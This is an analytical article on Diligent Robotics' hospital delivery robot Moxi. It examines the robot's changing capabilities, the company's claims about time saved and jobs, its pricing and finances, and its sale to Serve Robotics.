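During the trials, Moxi's arm handled the supplies. MIT Technology Review's 2019 profile *Vivian Chu* describes the robot picking up items such as syringes and leaving them in drawers outside patients' rooms. Where a hospital had no suitable drawers, the company fitted something like a mailbox to the wall.

Five years later the arm had a different job. Demaitre (2024), in *Moxi reaches milestone of 100,000 autonomous elevator rides in hospitals*, describes its purpose as opening doors and pressing lift buttons. Staff now load and unload the drawers.

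This was a sensible change, though it gave up part of the original plan. In 2018 Thomaz had stressed that Moxi needed no help at either end of a task, which was the main advantage a robot with an arm had over the simpler delivery robots already in hospitals. Now a nurse or technician has to be there to load it. The arm still gives Moxi an advantage over robots that can't open doors, which Thomaz in 2019 called the biggest architectural challenge.

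The new job also made less use of the founders' research. One of Chu's laboratory robots could adjust its pull when a drawer was already half open. MIT Technology Review reported that she hoped to add similar abilities to future versions of Moxi, which suggests the trial robots lacked them.

### Making a feature ready for hospitals

Thomaz told Roberts that Diligent's head of engineering, Starr Corbin, calls a feature "feature complete" once the research team has shown that it works, but "production ready" only after a further phase of engineering has prepared it for daily use.

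By November 2024, the company said, Moxi had completed 110,000 lift rides by itself. With a 99 percent success rate, that many attempts would have included about 1,100 failures, any of which might have delayed a patient's medication. That rate would look excellent in a demonstration but still cause trouble every week in a busy hospital. Pressing a fixed button reliably is probably also easier for a robot than picking any packet out of any bin, which would have been another reason to narrow the arm's job.

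Hospital Wi-Fi was a less expected problem. Moxi regularly connects to online services, and Thomaz said the company had "no clue how terrible" the networks would be. Engineers spent a long time adding a cellular backup, which the robot had to use sparingly because mobile data is expensive.

### Moxi 2.0

Diligent Robotics began sending Moxi 2.0 to hospitals in August, ten months after unveiling it (Diligent Robotics, 2026). The company says the new robot has ten times the computing power of the old one and perceives its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster. Thomaz said the first model often had to move cautiously around people, doors and carts.

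Faster perception helps because a robot keeps moving while it processes sensor data. At one metre per second, it travels half a metre during a half-second delay, but only five centimetres if the delay is a tenth as long. Deliveries won't become ten times faster, because Moxi still has to keep to a safe speed and wait for lifts. The company promises faster deliveries but doesn't give times for either model.

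Moxi 2.0 can run for up to nine hours at a time and 18 hours a day, and it charges 30 percent faster. A 2019 profile in MIT Technology Review reported a higher figure for the trial robots, 22 hours of work a day with two hours for charging, but this may include time spent waiting for a task. The improvement is hard to judge because the company doesn't give a comparable running time for the first model.

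The supply of the wheeled base is less certain. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), Zebra Technologies bought Fetch Robotics, which made the base, in 2021. In December 2025, news emerged that Zebra was winding down its mobile robot division, and Skild AI bought the division in April 2026. This left customers such as Diligent unsure what would happen to the product.

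Buying a base from Fetch had saved Diligent work but left it dependent on other companies' decisions. Diligent told The Robot Report that it had made Moxi 2.0 modular so that it could keep the Fetch base or change to another. The modular design makes the mechanical part of a switch easier, but Diligent would still have to check that a new base fitted through hospital spaces and worked with its software, as it had with Fetch's in 2018.

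### Learning from a fleet instead of a teacher

Moxi 2.0 also learns differently. Diligent has trained what it calls a world model on data from Moxis in all its hospitals. The term usually means software that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change and what its actions will do. Software updates bring what the model has learned to the robots. Robotics 24/7's *Diligent Robotics humanoid MMR performs one million deliveries* reports that the company analyses several terabytes of data from its robots each week.

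The founders' earlier idea was human-guided learning, in which a person on site teaches the robot. Volunteers had taught Curi to open a drawer this way. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* describes a very similar lesson for Moxi, in which the software also records an object's weight, appearance and sound. Moxi had to learn each supply room separately, using visual cues to find the bins.

A teacher can show a robot what matters in a particular room with a few examples. But somebody has to repeat the lesson for a different room, and nobody can demonstrate everything that might happen in a corridor. Fleet learning is better suited to rare events. A bed may block a lift door in an awkward way only once a month in one hospital, but a company with robots in more than 25 hospitals will see it far more often.

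Fleet data are limited because they mostly cover what the robots already do. Moxi spends its time driving, opening doors and riding lifts, so its records probably contain little about taking a packet out of a crowded bin. In October 2025 Diligent Robotics said it was developing a model for "complex manipulation" as well as navigation. If the company wants Moxi to gather supplies by itself again, it may well need people to demonstrate the task.

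Diligent Robotics' website, *People + robots working together make the best team*, still lists the older approach, human-guided learning, among the company's technologies. The company description in the October 2025 announcement also included it, but the August 2026 description doesn't mention it.

Patients in the trials suspected that Moxi's eyes were recording them, and collecting data from every robot also raises that concern. Diligent Robotics says that Moxi 2.0 captures "richer signals" from working hospitals and that these go to the company's online training system. The company doesn't explain in its announcement whether the signals include images of patients and visitors, or how it protects any such images.

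## Has Moxi done what the company said it would?

Diligent Robotics used to describe its robots as "human-centered" and "socially intelligent". It used "social intelligence" to mean software and behaviour that let a robot take account of people and show them what it will do next. By August 2026 it was calling itself a "physical AI company", using the industry's term for AI that controls machines in the real world, but the same announcement still included the phrase "socially intelligent".

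The newer wording matches how the company's owner, Serve Robotics, which makes robots that deliver food along pavements, describes Moxi. In *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, Kashani, Serve's co-founder and chief executive, writes that Moxi frees nurses to spend more time with patients. Kashani also values hospitals as crowded, multi-storey places where Serve's software can learn, and wants indoor and outdoor robots to share "one autonomy stack", meaning the same underlying software. Moxi therefore has a second purpose, gathering experience for other robots, which helps nurses only if the improved software is also used in hospitals.

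The promise to hospitals has changed less. Diligent says that staff will gain time for patients, that the robot takes over tasks rather than jobs, and that the service can pay for itself. Good evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for another, and the claims partly conflict.

### Have staff gained time for patients?

Moxi is in regular use. Wessling (2026), in *Serve Robotics to acquire hospital logistics provider Diligent Robotics*, reports that the robots were working in more than 25 hospitals and had completed over 1.25 million tasks. Kashani put the fleet at about 100 robots, or roughly four per hospital. These figures come from the companies. Wessling counts "tasks" rather than the "autonomous deliveries" Kashani counts, which could matter because Moxi's jobs in the early trials included checking signs and restocking shelves.

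The time Moxi saves staff depends not just on the number of deliveries but on how long a person would have taken and whether a person would have gone at all. Children's Hospital Los Angeles reports 40,000 deliveries and 16,000 hours saved, figures that Diligent Robotics included in its August 2026 announcement. That is an average of 24 minutes per delivery.

Twenty-four minutes is a long time for one errand. A person walking at an ordinary pace would cover about 1.9 kilometres in that time, although a trip to the pharmacy can also include waiting for a lift or standing in a queue. Diligent's own figures from the 2019 trial in Houston implied a saving of five and a half minutes per task. Those tasks were mostly short trips for supplies, so a delivery between distant departments should save more, but a fourfold difference needs explaining.

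The explanation may lie in how the hours were counted, and there are several ways to do it:

- Timing staff on the same errands before the robot arrived, then subtracting the time they now spend calling, loading and unloading it. This would be the most convincing method.
- Adding up the robot's own journey times. This would exaggerate the saving wherever Moxi is slower than a person.
- Multiplying the number of deliveries by a standard allowance. The result would depend on whoever chose the allowance.

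The ratio is exactly 0.4 hours, which might reflect a standard allowance, but both totals are rounded, so it could easily be a coincidence. Any of these methods could also count too many trips, because a robot might record five deliveries for items that a technician would carry to one ward in a single trip.

Nationwide, 1.25 million deliveries would have saved 500,000 hours if each saved 24 minutes, but about 115,000 hours if each saved five and a half minutes.

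Even an accurate count of hours saved would not show whether staff spent them with patients. To test the company's promise properly, researchers would have to compare nurses on similar wards with and without Moxi, measuring time at the bedside as well as time spent walking.

### Does the robot take over tasks or jobs?

In response to the worry that Moxi will take people's jobs, Thomaz says that no whole hospital job suits automation. Her argument is persuasive in the case of nurses, who assess patients, give treatment and notice when something is wrong. Moxi does none of that. The 16,000 hours reported in Los Angeles equal nearly eight years of full-time work, but if they were spread across hundreds of nurses, no single job would disappear.

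The argument is weaker for people who mainly carry things, such as hospital couriers, who spend much of the day on the trips that Moxi makes. Pharmacy technicians have a wider range of duties, but delivery can still take up part of a shift. If a hospital has four couriers and a robot takes over a quarter of each one's work, the hospital could manage with three, even though no whole job has been automated. Thomaz's reply is right about what the robot can do, but staffing depends on how the hospital divides the remaining work.

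A hospital could also use the time saved to clear a backlog or to cover jobs it can't fill. At UTMB's Angleton Danbury campus, the robots relieve nurses and technicians for whom deliveries are a side task, but in a hospital with a full courier team they would be doing the couriers' main work. A promise of no layoffs would only partly address a union's concerns, because an employer can also cut jobs by not replacing people who retire.

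The comments Tietze and McBride collected in the Texas trials don't help much here, because they came from nurses, patient care assistants and managers. Couriers and pharmacy technicians might reasonably see the robot differently.

Moxi also creates work, mostly outside the hospital. Diligent's accounts include pay for staff who look after robots in the field or support them from a remote operating center. Some of the work has therefore moved from the hospital to its supplier, and the people who lose delivery work may not get the new jobs.

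### Can a hospital recover the cost?

Diligent sells robots as a service, which means that the customer pays for the use of a robot, with support and updates included, and does not buy it. The audited accounts in Serve Robotics' filing describe three kinds of fee:

- Availability fees, for the hours a robot is on site and ready to work
- Utilization fees, for the hours it is actively performing tasks
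- Annual subscriptions, at a fixed price

Some contracts add a nonrefundable setup fee. Diligent sold the hardware outright in "a limited instance", according to the accounts.

None of these fees depends on how much time staff save. With a utilization fee, the company can even earn more when the robot is slower, because a delivery that takes twice as long costs the hospital twice as much. A hospital that pays by the hour should therefore check the cost per delivery, particularly when a faster model arrives.

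The accounts don't give a price per robot, but revenue of $9.0 million in 2025, divided among about 100 robots, comes to roughly $90,000 each. An hour of a nurse's time might cost the hospital $60, including benefits. If the fleet, which started small, averaged 50 robots over its five years of operation, each robot would have made about 14 deliveries a day.

| Time saved per delivery | Value of time saved in a year, at 14 deliveries a day | Deliveries a day needed to cover $90,000 |
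|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | About $123,000 | 10 |
| 5.5 minutes | About $28,000 | 45 |

Moxi would comfortably cover its fee at the Los Angeles figure but fall far short at the Houston figure. The true saving for a typical pharmacy or laboratory delivery is probably between the two, so whether Moxi pays for itself could vary by hospital. A large site with long corridors and no pneumatic tubes has the best chance. Moxi is less likely to pay for itself if it replaces a courier's time instead of a nurse's, because each hour saved is worth less.

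If nurses spend the hours they gain with patients, as Diligent promises, the hospital's wage bill stays the same. The hospital then has to justify the robot's cost through better care, less overtime or nurses who stay longer in their jobs. It could recover the money more directly by employing fewer people, but Diligent says Moxi is not meant for that. More time with patients is a reasonable thing for a hospital to pay for, as long as it doesn't also expect those hours to reduce its wage bill.

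### What do the remote staff do?

The accounts list the remote operating center as a direct cost of providing the service, along with robot services and field services. They don't describe what its staff do. The work could range from answering a hospital's calls to steering a robot through a doorway, and Moxi would be much less autonomous if staff had to steer it.

A robot can be largely autonomous and still need occasional help from a person. If a delivery had ten steps, such as opening a door or entering a lift, and the robot completed each step 99 times in 100, about one delivery in ten would run into a problem. With 100 robots each making 14 deliveries a day, there would be around 134 problems a day. If a remote worker needed five minutes to solve each one, the fleet would require about 11 hours of work a day.

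If the robots instead needed constant supervision, with one person watching every ten of them for 18 hours a day, the same fleet would require 180 hours of work a day. Hospitals might not notice the difference, since the medicine would still arrive. But the amount of supervision would largely determine whether adding robots brought in money for Diligent or mainly added staff.

This also affects how to read the delivery total. A company might call a delivery autonomous only if nobody touched the controls, or even if a person had to clear one obstacle before the robot could finish. Interventions per 100 deliveries would be far more informative than the total.

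### Did the service pay for the company?

In 2025, Moxi did not do what the company said it would. The accounts in Serve Robotics' filing show that Diligent spent more on running the service than customers paid for it, not counting the costs of research, sales or management.

| Diligent Robotics in 2025 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 9.0 |
| Direct costs | 10.4 |
| Research and development | 6.8 |
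| General and administrative | 5.7 |
| Sales and marketing | 3.7 |
| Indirect costs of operations | 2.8 |
| Interest and other net expenses | 2.4 |
| Net loss | 22.7 |

Diligent spent $1.15 in direct costs for every dollar of revenue, so adding hospitals on the same terms would have made its loss bigger. It also spent heavily on research and growth, which is a common reason young technology companies lose money.

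The robots themselves accounted for at most $2.5 million of Diligent's direct costs, since that was the company's total depreciation for the year (the cost of equipment spread over its useful life). The remaining direct costs, at least $7.9 million, were mostly for staff, data and software. Keeping the robots working therefore used up at least 88 cents of each dollar of revenue, before counting the cost of the machines. Cheaper hardware alone would not have made Diligent profitable. It needed robots that required less human help or customers who would pay more.

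### How Diligent ran out of money

After the seed rounds, Diligent raised several larger rounds by selling preferred shares, which give investors priority over ordinary shareholders. The accounts list all its preferred shares at $106.2 million. This suggests that investors had put in much more than the $50 million Kelly reported, though the figure isn't an exact record of cash received.

The falling price of Diligent's shares shows that investors were losing confidence. The accounts imply that the main Series B shares cost $4.81 each, those in the next round cost $1.70, and those sold in 2025 cost 89 cents. To raise about $15 million in 2025, Diligent promised that round's investors twice their money back if the company was sold, ahead of ordinary shareholders.

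Diligent also borrowed $3 million from Silicon Valley Bank in 2020, and the bank later allowed it to borrow up to $15 million. In May 2025 Diligent repaid the bank and took a $10 million loan from Eastward Fund Management at 13.25 percent interest. Eastward offered another $5 million if Diligent reached annual revenue of $20 million by March 2026 and two consecutive quarters with a gross margin of at least 30 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs. Diligent ended 2025 with less than half the required revenue and a gross margin of minus 15 percent.

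By then Diligent had $1.05 million in cash, enough for about 19 days at the year's average rate of spending. The Eastward loan required it to hold at least $2 million, so it was in default. On Christmas Eve it arranged short-term loans from its founders and an outside lender. By the end of the year it had borrowed $1.1 million this way, including $600,000 from insiders, Chu among them. The lenders would get double their money if somebody bought the company. Those terms were generous, but without the loans the company might have closed within weeks.

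According to the accounts, Diligent's losses raised substantial doubt about whether it could continue for another year, and the sale to Serve removed that doubt. The founders therefore needed a buyer, whatever else they hoped to gain from joining a larger company.

### What did Serve pay?

Serve Robotics announced its purchase of Diligent on 20 January 2026 and completed it a week later. Wessling gives the price as $29 million, with up to $5.3 million more if Diligent met certain milestones. But according to Diligent's accounts in a later Serve filing, the $29 million included the $5.3 million, and Diligent's debts reduced what its shareholders received.

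Serve's preliminary estimate of what it actually paid is $25.7 million, made up of $20.1 million in cash, $2.5 million in Serve shares and a possible milestone payment that Serve valued at $3.1 million.

Most of the cash evidently went to Diligent's lenders. Diligent repaid $11.0 million to Eastward and $4.0 million in short-term loans. On the day it signed the merger agreement, it also agreed to pay Zebra Technologies, which owned the maker of Moxi's wheeled base, $5.0 million for stock and a licence to some of Zebra's software and designs. These three sums add up almost exactly to Serve's cash payment. The Zebra deal gave Diligent some protection against losing the supplier of its base, but left even less for investors.

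Preferred shareholders were entitled to $114.9 million before ordinary shareholders could receive anything. The Serve shares they got at closing were worth about two cents for each dollar of that claim. Counting Serve's estimate of the milestone payment, they stood to receive about five cents in total. Ordinary shares and employees' stock options became worthless.

Employees who stayed did better than the investors, at least at first. Serve assumed 1.3 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to staff. At the closing price of $12.77 a share, they were worth about $16.8 million, several times what the investors received. Serve's share price then fell. *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the shares reached only $3.22 on 6 November, even after rising by more than a third that day. At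 that price the units were worth about $4.2 million.

### The hospital business under Serve

Kashani told Wessling that Serve wanted to work indoors and take on jobs that need an arm. Serve had grown from 100 robots to 2,000 in a year and thought its manufacturing and software could help Diligent grow in a similar way. Some hospitals had also said they would value a robot that could go outside, presumably to reach other buildings. Thomaz was to keep leading Diligent after the sale. Chu, originally its chief technology officer, had become chief innovation officer by December 2025.

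Serve's early reports were positive. Serve Robotics (2026) described the integration of Diligent as "on plan" in its first-quarter results. In Serve Robotics' *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Kashani said that hospitals had signed seven multi-year contract extensions that year and that two new hospitals had joined. The extensions are probably the best evidence so far that customers value Moxi. These hospitals had already used the robot and seen the bills, and they signed for several years, whereas Diligent's 2025 accounts describe its contracts as typically bringing in revenue for less than a year. Seven is still a small number for a customer base of more than 25 hospitals, though some of the others may not have been due for renewal.

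The claims about profit are harder to accept. Kashani spoke of "attractive margins" in hospitals, and Serve's finance chief, Brian Read, called them strong, but neither gave a figure. Serve's gross margin that quarter was minus 271 percent, so even a business that only broke even on direct costs would have raised the average. Diligent did not break even on those costs in 2025. It may have done so since, but Serve would need to publish the hospital accounts separately to show it.

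Diligent's revenue may have fallen. On the same call, the analyst Mike Latimore asked whether Diligent was still on track for about $7 million in revenue in 2026. Read said Diligent's strength would continue but declined to give its revenue separately. At the 2025 rate, Diligent would have brought in about $8.4 million between the sale and the end of the year.

Diligent nevertheless matters a great deal to its new owner. In August Serve cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million, after deliveries through Uber declined. Serve Robotics (2026) reported that recurring revenue, which includes the hospital contracts, rose to more than half of total revenue in the second quarter. Sanders reports that Serve raised the forecast to $12 million in November, after a quarter with $2.8 million in revenue and a net loss of $59.2 million. If Latimore's figure is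 about right, hospital robots will supply more than half of Serve's revenue for the year.

Serve had more than $198 million in cash and securities at the end of September, so Diligent is no longer within days of running out of money. But Serve is cutting costs and looking for overlapping administrative work to combine. Kashani told investors in August that Diligent was working on cheaper, more reliable hardware so that it could then expand quickly. Judging by the 2025 accounts, improving reliability is more urgent than making the robots cheaper, because Diligent spent far more on people and data than on the robots.
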